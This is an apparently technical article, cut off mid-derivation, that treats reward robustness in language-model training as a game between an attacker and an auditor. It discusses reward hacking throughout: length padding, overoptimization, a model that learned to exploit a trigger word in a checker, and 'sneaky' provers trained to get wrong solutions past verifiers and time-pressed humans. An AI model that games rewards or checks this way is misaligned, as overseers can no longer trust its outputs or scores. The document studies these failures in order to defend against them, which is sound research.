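# Reward Robustness as a Zero-Sum Game Between an Attacker and an Auditor

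## Learned rewards, reward hacking and zero-sum games

Reinforcement learning improves a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each output for each input, by making high-reward outputs more likely. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is a response. Developers would like the reward to equal the true reward R, which is how good a response is by the standard they care about, but people cannot judge every response that a training run produces. Training therefore uses either a learned reward R̂, which is a second model's estimate of R, or a program that checks the response. Both make mistakes, and training tends to make the responses they wrongly score highly more likely. One way to make the reward more robust is to search for these mistakes deliberately, through a zero-sum game between an attacker and an auditor. The attacker searches for outputs that score high but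 are bad, and the auditor adjusts the scoring so that few of them remain.

### Fitting a reward to preferences

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that produces one number, R̂(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. People find it easier to say which of two responses they prefer than to put a figure on either, so the training data consists of prompts with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the scores to the choices:

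P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(R̂(x, y⁺) − R̂(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores predict a coin toss. A lead of one point predicts that people choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, a lead of three points 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, or equivalently minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss:

L = −E[log σ(R̂(x, y⁺) − R̂(x, y⁻))]

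A pair the model ranks correctly by three points adds about 0.05 to the loss, while one it ranks wrongly by three points adds about 3.05, so confident mistakes dominate the fitting.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the loss depends only on these differences, adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction, and a raw score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. Any measure of how wrong R̂ is must therefore compare one response, or one policy, with another.

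### Training a policy on the score

Write V_π(R̂) for the average learned reward that a policy π earns over the inputs and its own outputs. In the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers maximize this average minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

maximize V_π(R̂) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the policy matches the reference policy. If the reference policy gives a response to a prompt with probability one in a thousand and the new policy always gives it, the divergence on that prompt is 6.9 nats. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat.

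The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(R̂(x, y)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.1, a one-point lead in score multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^10, about 22,000. The penalty thus protects against responses that the reference policy would almost never give. It does not distinguish real quality from overestimated reward, since both enter the exponent in the same way.

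### Verifiers

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, a check that accepts a response (reward 1) or rejects it (reward 0). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts verifiers by what they compare a response with. Answer checkers extract the final answer and test whether it matches a reference. Execution-based checkers run the response, for example a program against unit tests. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge the response against a reference.

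Verifiers can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as the checker accepted 33.6% of wrong responses. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an attacker making repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect.

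A verifier's error rate matters less than whether the policy can trigger the errors. In a controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any response containing the word "python". By the end of training, the model solved 0.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. Random errors mostly slowed learning, and the model did not exploit the trigger when it worked only half the time.

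### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the learned reward while the true reward falls. In a widely used definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), a learned reward is hackable if some policy π′ has a higher V(R̂) but a lower V(R) than another policy π. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) use "hack" to mean a wrong response that the verifier accepts. Training raises the acceptance rate and gives hacks the same credit as correct responses. If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the share of hacks among accepted responses grows from 10% to 40%, the reward rises by a third, but the rate of correct responses falls from 54% to 48%.

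Padding is the familiar way to exploit a reward model. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between long answers to questions. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). They then sorted answers into length bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward had improved within each band. These improvements accounted for only 2% of the total gain, and the rest came from the shift to longer answers. On a second dataset, of technical questions, they accounted for about half. The researchers also trained a policy by rewarding only length, up to a target. It beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons by simulated judges, against 58% for the policy trained on the reward model. The effect persists in newer models. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward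 Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, saw Llama-3.1-8B's answers grow from 142 to 341 tokens.

These figures establish where the reward came from but do not fully establish that the answers got worse, because a longer answer can be more informative and the simulated judges may themselves favour length. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives better evidence of a decline in true reward. Optimizing a reward model at first produced summaries that people liked better, but further optimization produced summaries that they liked less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

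Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the curve. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label the comparisons for training smaller reward models and to score the policies trained against those models. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty coefficient). As d grows, the score rises, peaks and falls. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance and had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

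How far it is safe to optimize a learned reward depends on the data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that with M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. The budget should therefore grow with log M, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra movement. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fit the law closely. The derivation assumes that someone chooses the pairs to compare in advance, without any knowledge of which responses are good. It therefore doesn't cover comparisons picked because the current reward model gets them wrong, which are the ones an attacker would supply.

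Developers also cannot rely on watching the training run for signs of hacking. Moya and colleagues prove this for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response. The verifier gives identical rewards whether everything it accepts is correct or some of it is wrong. The samples, gradients and policies therefore have the same distributions in both cases, and an alarm that uses only this record must go off equally often in both. Since a longer record does not help, an auditor needs information that the reward under audit does not contain, such as correctness labels from another source.

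### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number describes each outcome. The row player wants it high and the column player wants it low. Von Stengel, in *Equilibrium Computation in Games*, gives this small example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom | −2 | 2 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against an opponent's fixed strategy. If the row player chooses Top, the column player's best response is Right, for a payoff of 0. The row player then does better by switching to Bottom, for 2. The column player responds with Left, for −2, and the row player returns to Top, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. The outcome also depends on who commits first. If the row player must announce a choice first, it can secure only 0, by playing Top, while a column player who announces first can hold the payoff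 to 1 by playing Left.

Randomizing closes this gap. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each choice. If the row player chooses Top with probability p, the average payoff is 3p − 2 against Left and 2 − 2p against Right. These are equal at p = 4/5, where both are 0.4. If the column player chooses Left with probability 2/5, the average payoff is 0.4 whether the row player chooses Top or Bottom, so no opponent can raise it above 0.4. With these strategies, neither player can gain by changing alone. Such a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, or saddle point, and 0.4 is the value of the game.

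John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many choices has such a value once the players may randomize. With f(x, y) for the average payoff when the row player uses x and the column player uses y, his minimax theorem states:

max over x of min over y of f(x, y) = min over y of max over x of f(x, y)

The left side can never exceed the right. A general version of the theorem guarantees that they are equal when both sets of strategies are convex (any blend of two strategies is also a strategy) and compact (closed and bounded, in ordinary finite-dimensional cases), and the payoff is continuous, concave in the maximizer's choice and convex in the minimizer's. Suppose the payoff is f(x, y) = (x − y)², where the maximizer chooses x and the minimizer chooses y, both between 0 and 1. If the minimizer moves second, it copies x and holds the payoff to 0. If it moves first,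 its best choice is y = 1/2, and the maximizer then picks 0 or 1 and gets 1/4. The two sides differ because the payoff is convex in x, not concave. If the maximizer may toss a coin to choose between 0 and 1, both sides equal 1/4. The problem is worse in games between neural networks, because the payoff is generally neither concave nor convex as a function of the networks' weights.

Away from equilibrium, the duality gap measures how much the two players together could still gain by switching to best responses:

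gap(x, y) = max over x′ of f(x′, y) − min over y′ of f(x, y′)

If each player in the table chooses by tossing a fair coin, the payoff averages 0.25. The row player could raise it to 0.5 by switching to Top, and the column player could lower it to −0.5 by switching to Left, so the gap is 1. The gap is never negative and is zero exactly at equilibrium. If it is at most δ, neither player can gain more than δ by changing strategy alone, as *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games* (2025) shows for games given by a matrix.

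*A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) proposed using the duality gap to monitor the training of generative adversarial networks, in which a generator imitates real data and a discriminator tries to tell the imitations from the real data. Computing the gap exactly for these networks is NP-hard, according to *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020). One can estimate it by training each player against a fixed opponent, but the estimate will be too low if this training doesn't find the best response.

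### The 2016 proposal

The idea of turning the reward into a player comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so might close its eyes. The paper lists "adversarial reward functions" among a dozen or so possible defences. It argues that the learner is a potentially powerful agent with every incentive to exploit its reward, while the reward is static and cannot respond. It therefore suggests making the reward an agent too, one that searches for situations that the learner rates highly and a human labels as bad. The paper compares this with generative adversarial networks and adds that the checking agent would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense" that it does not explain.

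The proposal is one paragraph long and includes no algorithm or experiment. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that relying on human annotators in this way would be expensive and difficult. Systems built since 2025 attempt it with automatic signals in place of most of the human labels. Bukharin and colleagues built one such system, Adv-RM, around disagreement between two reward models, while Beigi and colleagues train a separate detector against a policy that tries to evade it.

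## How the game between attacker and auditor is defined

The 2016 proposal named two opposing agents but did not specify what either gains or loses. Turning it into a game requires defining the choices available to each player and a payoff that the attacker tries to raise and the auditor tries to lower.

### Players and strategies

The attacker chooses a policy π from a set Π. The auditor chooses a learned reward R̂ from a set 𝓡, such as all the scoring functions that a network of a given size can compute. The payoff compares the policy's average score V_π(R̂) with its average true reward V_π(R).

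A larger Π gives the attacker more ways to expose errors, so it can only raise the payoff under best play, while a larger 𝓡 can only lower it. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) allows every policy whose responses the reference policy could also produce. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) allows a much smaller set, in which the attacker draws n responses from a fixed model and keeps the one that scores highest under some reward model. This attacker takes little compute, but the theory then covers only policies of this kind. For policies trained with reinforcement learning, the paper's evidence is experimental.

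### Three payoffs

The two-sided gap is |V_π(R) − V_π(R̂)|. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose it for learned simulators and extend it to reward models. With this gap, the attacker gains as much from a policy whose value the reward model underestimates as from one whose value it overestimates.

Because the absolute value is taken after averaging, errors of opposite sign cancel. If a policy's responses score one point too high on half the prompts and one point too low on the other half, its gap is zero. The attacker should therefore choose either the most over-scored response on every prompt or the most under-scored response on every prompt, whichever gives the larger gap. It never needs to randomize its response to a prompt. In a related result, Dann and colleagues prove that if a simulator gives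 the right value for every deterministic policy, it also does so for every randomized one.

The one-sided payoff, V_π(R̂) − V_π(R), counts only over-scoring. It is negative for a policy that R̂ underrates, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one. This payoff models reward hacking more closely, since reward hacking depends on overrated outputs.

For a verifier, the natural payoff is the chance that the policy produces a wrong output and the verifier accepts it. The attacker's best response to each prompt is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, if one exists, so the largest payoff is the share of prompts with such an output. This payoff resembles over-scoring, with correctness as the true reward and acceptance as the learned reward, but the two can differ. Suppose 10% of a policy's outputs are wrong but accepted, and another 10% are right but rejected. The average over-scoring is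 zero because the errors cancel, but the verifier payoff is 10%. None of the three payoffs includes a penalty for checking, and penalizing the auditor for each check would change the equilibrium.

### Rejecting everything

The auditor can bring the verifier payoff to zero by rejecting every output. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, it can likewise bring the largest over-scoring to zero by giving every output a 0. If scores have no lower limit, the auditor has no best strategy, because subtracting another 100 points from every score always lowers the payoff by another 100 and leaves training unchanged.

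*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes the general trade-off, in which pessimism reduces overestimation errors but adds underestimation errors. Underestimation is also harder to discover later. A policy trained on the reward avoids outputs that the reward scores too low, so these outputs rarely appear in the samples that people check.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human preferences to correct a hand-written reward, assuming that the reward's only errors are scores that are too high. In one test, the researchers violated this assumption by using a grid world where the hand-written reward penalized visits to three of nine tomato squares that the true reward favours. The method still reached near-optimal performance, but it needed more preferences than it did when the reward's only errors were scores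 that were too high.

A one-sided game therefore needs a second requirement, that good outputs still score well. Research on prover-verifier games, in which one model argues for an answer and another decides whether to believe it, states this requirement precisely. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, ask for two properties:

- **Soundness:** no prover can get the verifier to accept a wrong answer.
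- **Completeness:** some prover can always get the verifier to accept when the answer is right.

A verifier that rejects everything is sound but not complete. A complete verifier need not accept every right answer, because it may reject a correct solution whose argument takes a form it cannot check.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a verifier loss that counts errors on solutions from both an honest model and a "sneaky" model that tries to get wrong answers accepted. A verifier that rejects everything is therefore penalized for every right answer. Beigi and colleagues similarly train their detector on both responses that people preferred and the attacker's outputs. Strictly speaking, the prover-verifier games are no longer zero-sum, because both players gain when a correct answer passes.

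The way developers state the requirement can also reduce accuracy. An earlier game required one model to be both correct and easy to check. Kim and Lee report that it scored about 60% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They divided the work between a solver trained for correctness and a translator that must rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver scored 57.0% alone and 56.9% with the translator, while their version of the single-model game scored 22.3%. They acknowledge that part of the difference may be because the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

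For a reward model, the second requirement is usually a good fit to the recorded preferences. Xu and colleagues solve this problem, where L is the Bradley–Terry loss and λ a weight:

min over R̂ of max over π of [V_π(R̂) − V_{π_ref}(R̂)] + λ · L(R̂)

The game's objective leaves out the true reward, R. The auditor's problem stays the same, because V_π(R) is constant once the policy is fixed, so lowering the over-scoring is the same as lowering the score. But the attacker now looks for outputs with high scores, whether or not they deserve them. The auditor therefore lowers the scores of good outputs along with bad ones, and only the preference data keeps the scores of good outputs high. If λ, the weight on the preference data, is very large, the result is an ordinary reward model. If it is very small, the auditor can ignore the data.

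Xu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. When they drew several summaries and kept the highest-scoring one, the pessimistic reward model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. They also used this reward model to train a policy without a KL penalty. The policy moved far from the reference policy and generally matched or beat established methods.

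A stricter form of the requirement lets the auditor choose any reward consistent with the data, but no other. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, observe that outputs outside the data then tend to get low scores, so a policy that maximizes the reward avoids them. They consider a core part of the problem to be balancing enough pessimism to prevent hacking with enough freedom to learn.

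### An example with three outputs

Take a single prompt with three possible outputs. Output A has true reward 1, B has 0.5 and C has 0. The auditor cannot tell A from C, perhaps because C is a fluent imitation of A with a false result, so it must give both the same score s. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and B gets its correct score of 0.5. The attacker's best payoff depends on s:

| Score s of A and C | Largest over-scoring | Largest two-sided gap |
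|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, on A |
| 0.5 | 0.5, on C | 0.5, on A and on C |
| 1 | 1, on C | 1, on C |

Under the over-scoring payoff, the auditor chooses s = 0 and the value of the game is zero, even though a policy trained on this reward always gives B and never A, the best output. The auditor could also lower B's score to 0 without changing the value, but the reward would then provide no training signal.

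Under the two-sided payoff, the reward is wrong by 1 − s on A and by s on C. The larger of these errors is smallest at s = 0.5, where both are 0.5. At equilibrium, the attacker tosses a fair coin to choose between the policy that always gives A and the policy that always gives C, so the payoff averages ½(1 − s) + ½s = 0.5 for every s. Always giving A would not work, because the auditor would respond with s = 1 and the error would disappear. Always giving C would fail in the same way, with s = 0. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so the value of the game is 0.5.

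In general, the outputs for one prompt fall into groups whose members the auditor cannot tell apart, and the auditor can give each group any score. The value of the game is half the largest difference in true reward between two outputs in the same group. Further optimization cannot lower this value. The auditor needs information that distinguishes A from C, such as the result of running a program or looking up a citation. A small value would limit how much true reward a trained policy can lose, but a value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 sets no such limit. At s = 0.5 all three outputs have the same score, so training does not favor any of them.

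An auditor that can tell outputs apart is in a better position than one that cannot, even if it has no data on some of them. Liu and colleagues give an example in which responses a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only data is one comparison that a won against b. They compare their pessimistic method with the one that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The older method removes b but may put half the probability on c, because the data contains nothing against it. The pessimistic method puts all the probability on a. The auditor can lower the score of c without lowering the score of a, which would be impossible if the two shared a score.

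### Who moves first

Developers normally finish a reward, freeze it and then train a policy on it. The policy adapts to the reward, and the auditor has no further move. The relevant number is therefore the payoff when the auditor chooses first:

min over R̂ of max over π of payoff(π, R̂)

In the reverse order, the auditor sees the policy before setting the scores. The resulting gap can never be higher than in the original order, and it may make the reward seem far more robust than it is. In the example, suppose the attacker must commit to a policy that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Its average true reward is p, so the auditor chooses s = p and the two-sided gap is zero. The same is true of every policy that also gives B. The reverse order therefore yields 0 instead of 0.5. Developers who keep refitting a reward to their latest policy can find it accurate on average in every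 round, even though each new policy could still exploit an error of 0.5.

Anil and colleagues studied how the order of play affects prover-verifier games. They compared eight versions, which differ in who commits first and when the players see the problem. A game in which one player, the leader, commits and the other responds is called a Stackelberg game. If the verifier leads and sees the problem only after committing, the players are at an equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound.

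The other orders fail for different reasons. If the prover leads, the verifier will adapt to whatever it sends, so the prover's best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing about the answer. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing its strategy, it can pick the constant answer that is right for that problem without learning to check anything. If both commit at once, before the problem appears, a complete and sound verifier is one possible equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover, because neither player can on its own establish a useful way of communicating.

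The result for a leading verifier carries over to language models. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves a version of it, and Kim and Lee prove another for their divided solver and translator. However, Kim and Lee, like Anil and colleagues, assume that the verifier can classify without error, at least when it gets suitable proofs. The three-output example violates this assumption. If the verifier cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, and the prover cannot present the right one in a way that is easier to check, the verifier must treat both alike and so cannot be both complete and sound.

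Anil and colleagues also tested their verifiers in the order that matters for deployment, freezing each verifier and then optimizing the prover's messages directly to convince it. On two small algorithmic tasks, verifiers from the adversarial game still made reliable decisions, but verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

### When the order stops mattering

The minimax theorem gives a game the same value in either order of play, but the two-sided gap does not meet the theorem's conditions as it stands. For a fixed reward, the gap is the absolute value of a quantity that is linear in the policy, so it is convex in the attacker's choice, where the theorem requires it to be concave. In the example at s = 0.5, always giving A and always giving C each have a gap of 0.5, but a policy that gives each half the time has a gap of zero.

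The attacker can fix this by randomizing over policies, as it did with the coin. Its payoff is then the average of the individual policies' gaps rather than the gap of the averaged policy, and it is linear in the probabilities the attacker assigns to the policies. In practice, the attacker would keep several attack policies and draw one for each evaluation.

The auditor's set 𝓡 must also be convex and compact. The example meets this condition because s can take any value from 0 to 1, so both orders of play give 0.5.

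The over-scoring payoff is linear in the policy, so the attacker needs only a single policy. Liu and colleagues prove that the game's value is the same whichever player moves first, for a version with a KL penalty and a loss for poor fit to the data. They assume a condition slightly weaker than convexity: for any two rewards and any weights, there must be a third reward whose payoff against every policy is no higher than the weighted average of the first two rewards' payoffs. Linear reward models satisfy this condition.

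The KL penalty in their game also leaves only one best policy for each reward. Liu and colleagues show that training on the auditor's best reward therefore also finds the policy that solves the problem in the reverse order. Equal values for the two orders do not guarantee this on their own. In the example, always giving A is a best response to s = 0.5, but it is not an equilibrium strategy, because the auditor would respond with s = 1.

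Neural networks of a fixed size break the convexity condition. Averaging the weights of two reward models does not in general produce a network that computes the average of their scores, and there may be no network of that size that does. A verifier that can only accept or reject is a simple nonconvex case, since the auditor must choose s = 0 or s = 1. If the auditor moves first, the attacker can always find a gap of 1, on A or on C, but if the attacker must first commit to probabilities, it can guarantee an expected gap of only 0.5. The order of moves therefore matters here even though the attacker may randomize.

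Averaging the scores of several networks would restore convexity, provided the auditor may use as many networks as it needs. For any policy, the gap of the averaged reward is at most the average of the separate gaps. However, every score would then require running several models. Dann and colleagues likewise guarantee an equilibrium for a payoff that is convex in the simulator and concave in the attacker's distribution over situations.

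### Scores relative to a reference policy

Because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences, preferences determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that changing this constant also leaves the optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective unchanged. Their training method relies on this freedom. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy π to express the reward:

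R̂(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in any comparison, and developers can fit the policy to the preferences without computing it.

The payoffs defined above do not have this invariance. If the auditor adds 100 to every score in the example, the largest two-sided gap rises from 0.5 to 100.5, although training on the new reward produces the same policy. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues had the same problem when they combined several reward models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). If each model's scores for a prompt are shifted by a different constant, the median or minimum of those scores is meaningless. They solved this by adding a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the scores towards zero. Reward models trained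 on ratings of single outputs, such as toxicity labels, do not need this correction.

The game can remove the constant by measuring how much each policy gains over the reference policy:

relative gap = |[V_π(R) − V_{π_ref}(R)] − [V_π(R̂) − V_{π_ref}(R̂)]|

Both policies receive the same prompts, so subtracting one policy's score from the other's cancels any term that depends only on the prompt. Xu et al. and Liu et al. subtract a fixed policy's score for this reason. The true and learned rewards must still use the same unit. The Bradley–Terry model sets a unit, so a true reward on a different scale would need to be converted.

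The value depends on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy in the example always gives B. Output A is then truly 0.5 better than the reference and C is 0.5 worse, while their learned scores relative to the reference are both s − 0.5. The best score is again s = 0.5, and the value remains 0.5. But if the reference policy always gives A, the learned reward gives C the same score as the reference when C is truly 1 worse. No choice of s changes this, so the value is 1. The relative gap includes the errors on both the reference policy and the attacker's policy, so it can be twice as large as the absolute gap. A good reference therefore produces outputs that the auditor can score reliably. Liu and colleagues require the comparison data to cover the reference policy, and in their experiments they use the preferred responses from the data as the reference.

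The second requirement is still necessary when policies are compared with a reference policy. The auditor can no longer win the one-sided game by lowering every score equally, but it can win by lowering the score of everything except what the reference policy produces. If B is the reference, the auditor sets s = 0. A and C then score 0.5 below B, no policy's advantage over B is overstated, and training never moves away from B.

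The reference also has to stay fixed, or at least within the data. Gupta and colleagues analyse a game that compares the policy with an opponent free to choose any response, under the preferences least favourable to the policy that the data allows. In their example, the data shows that y₁ beats y₂ but contains no comparison with y₃. The opponent can choose y₃, and the data allows preferences under which y₃ beats y₁, so the best policy in this game gives y₃ half the time. They fix this by restricting the opponent to responses that the data covers well, which in this example returns the policy to y₁.

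## What the value of the game would certify

Developers will train a policy on the learned reward, so they want it to withstand the attacker. The policy's regret is the true reward they lose by using it instead of the best available policy. If no policy in Π has a two-sided gap above ε, any policy in Π that maximizes the learned reward has a regret of at most 2ε. This is a guarantee about the reward, and it covers every such policy, whereas robust Markov decision processes and adversarial imitation learning give guarantees about a particular policy.

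### From a small gap to a small loss

Let π* be the policy in Π with the highest true reward and π̂ the policy in Π with the highest learned reward. Adding and subtracting the learned reward of both policies splits the regret, V_{π*}(R) − V_{π̂}(R), into three parts:

- V_{π*}(R) − V_{π*}(R̂), the under-scoring of the best policy. It is at most ε because π* belongs to Π.
- V_{π*}(R̂) − V_{π̂}(R̂), the difference in learned reward. It is at most 0 because no policy in Π has a higher learned reward than π̂.
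- V_{π̂}(R̂) − V_{π̂}(R), the over-scoring of the trained policy. It is at most ε because π̂ belongs to Π.

The sum is at most 2ε. The earlier example with outputs A, B and C reaches this bound. At the auditor's best score, s = 0.5, all three outputs score the same, so a policy that always gives C maximizes the learned reward. That policy loses 1 compared with always giving A, which equals 2ε because ε = 0.5 here.

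Real training rarely finds the exact maximum. If it stops η short of the highest learned reward, the regret can be as high as 2ε + η. A KL penalty can add up to β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) more, because staying near the reference policy can lower the learned reward. With β = 0.1 and a best policy 10 nats from the reference, this term is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. The relative gap, which measures each policy against the reference policy, also gives a bound of 2ε, since the reference policy's values cancel.

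In these formulas, ε is the largest gap of the reward that developers actually use. The value of the game is the smallest ε for any reward in 𝓡. If the game stopped short of equilibrium, the resulting reward may have a much larger ε.

The gap can be large even when the loss is zero. If R̂ is half of R, an output with a true reward of 1 has a gap of 0.5, and the bound allows a loss of 1. But maximizing R̂ still finds the best policy, because halving all the scores doesn't change their order.

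It is not enough for the highest learned reward to equal the highest true reward. Dann and colleagues consider this condition for simulators and reject it as far too weak, because two environments can have the same best achievable value but different policies that achieve it. In the three-output example, a reward that gives A a score of 0, B 0.5 and C 1 would meet the condition, and training on it would produce C.

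### Bounding over-scoring and under-scoring separately

Over-scoring hurts when it affects the trained policy. Nobody knows in advance which policy that will be, so over-scoring has to be small for all of them. Under-scoring matters only for the best policy:

regret ≤ max over π of [V_π(R̂) − V_π(R)] + [V_{π*}(R) − V_{π*}(R̂)]

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* proves a more general version. It replaces π* in the under-scoring term with any comparison policy, then adds how much less true reward that policy earns than π*. This can give a much tighter bound. Suppose the auditor in the three-output example scores A and C at 0, so R̂ over-scores nothing. Comparing with A gives a bound of 1, because A's score is 1 too low. Comparing with B gives a bound of 0.5, because B's score is correct and B is 0.5 worse than A. Training on this reward produces B, so the actual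 loss is also 0.5.

The same paper argues that estimates without pessimism often come close to the worst case, because in most real tasks bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and there is little data on most of them. Such an estimate will overrate some of the bad policies, and maximizing it tends to select one of those. Subtracting from each policy's estimated value the full margin by which it could be wrong removes the over-scoring term but doubles the margin for the comparison policy. Suppose the data determines the value of one near-optimal policy to within 0.05 and the values of the others only to within 0.5. Apart from that policy's own shortfall, the bound on regret is 0.55 without the subtraction and 0.10 with it.

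### Four premises

The algebra is hard to dispute, but the bound depends on four premises that may fail in practice:

- The attacker has found the largest gap in Π, not merely a large one.
- Π contains the policy that developers later train.
- The labels that separate good outputs from bad ones are right.
- The prompts in deployment resemble those in the game.

The accuracy of the labels matters because the attacker earns nothing from an output that both the learned reward and the labels overrate. If the labels misjudge the average true reward of some policies by up to η, the regret can reach 2(ε + η). Developers can measure a learned simulator's error by running the real system, but as Dann and colleagues point out, a learned reward's error is unknown and has to be found through human feedback.

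A skilled attacker can also mislead the people who give this feedback. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* trained a "sneaky" prover on grade-school math problems to write wrong solutions that a verifier would accept. As training went on, people working under time limits became less accurate at judging these solutions. Labels from such people would be least reliable on the outputs the attacker finds, so η could grow as the attacker improves.

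The researchers avoided this difficulty in training by using problems with known answers and counting a solution as correct if its final answer matched the known one. An invalid argument that happens to reach the right answer then counts as good, so a guarantee built on these labels covers only whether the final answer is right.

The premise about prompts is necessary because V_π is an average. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by 1 on one kind of prompt and exact on all others. If that kind makes up 0.1% of the prompts in the game but 20% of those in deployment, the largest gap in the game is 0.001, while the gap in deployment is 0.2.

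Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, make the same distinction for verifiers that check computer programs. A verifier with a low average error will probably judge a new program correctly, even if a prover can fool it with particular programs. They prove that minimizing the average error on enough data also controls the worst case under two conditions, which do not always hold. The worst error in the data must be close to the worst error overall, and the verifier with the lowest average error must also come close to the lowest possible worst error in the data. As an alternative, they add an adversary that also chooses the problems. Deployment then need not resemble the game's prompts, but the adversary must be able to produce any possible problem.

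### Limiting the attacker

Developers may train for longer than planned, start from a stronger model or draw more responses per prompt. Any of these changes can produce a policy outside the set Π that the game covered. For example, best-of-n selection draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. If 1% of a model's responses are bad but get the top score, best-of-4 selects a bad response 4% of the time, while best-of-100 does so 63% of the time. A game against a best-of-4 attacker would therefore badly understate the risk from a best-of-100 attacker.

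This does not show up in the learned reward. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the selected response scores at least as high as a single fresh sample with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99% for n = 100, but the regret can grow roughly as the square root of n. The paper also proves that if the reward model's errors are normally distributed, the average over-scoring of the selected response grows without limit as n increases.

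Allowing the attacker every possible policy would remove any doubt about which policies the guarantee covers, but it makes the guarantee very hard to obtain. On any one prompt, a policy's average over-scoring is a weighted average over its outputs, so it is highest when the policy always gives the most over-scored output. With 50,000 possible tokens at each position, there are about 10^4,699 responses of 1,000 tokens. If one of them on each prompt is worthless but gets a perfect score, the largest over-scoring is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if the reward is exact on every other response. For a learned reward, getting a useful value between 0 and 1 therefore usually requires limiting the attacker.

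A natural limit is the KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose that, on every prompt, the reference policy produces bad outputs that the verifier accepts with total probability p. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of reinforcement learning with noisy verifiers, splits the divergence exactly into two kinds of cost: changing the total probability of bad outputs, and changing proportions among the bad outputs or among the good ones. An attacker can avoid the second cost by leaving those proportions alone. Applied to bad accepted outputs and all the rest, this gives the lowest cost of producing bad accepted outputs with probability q:

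KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

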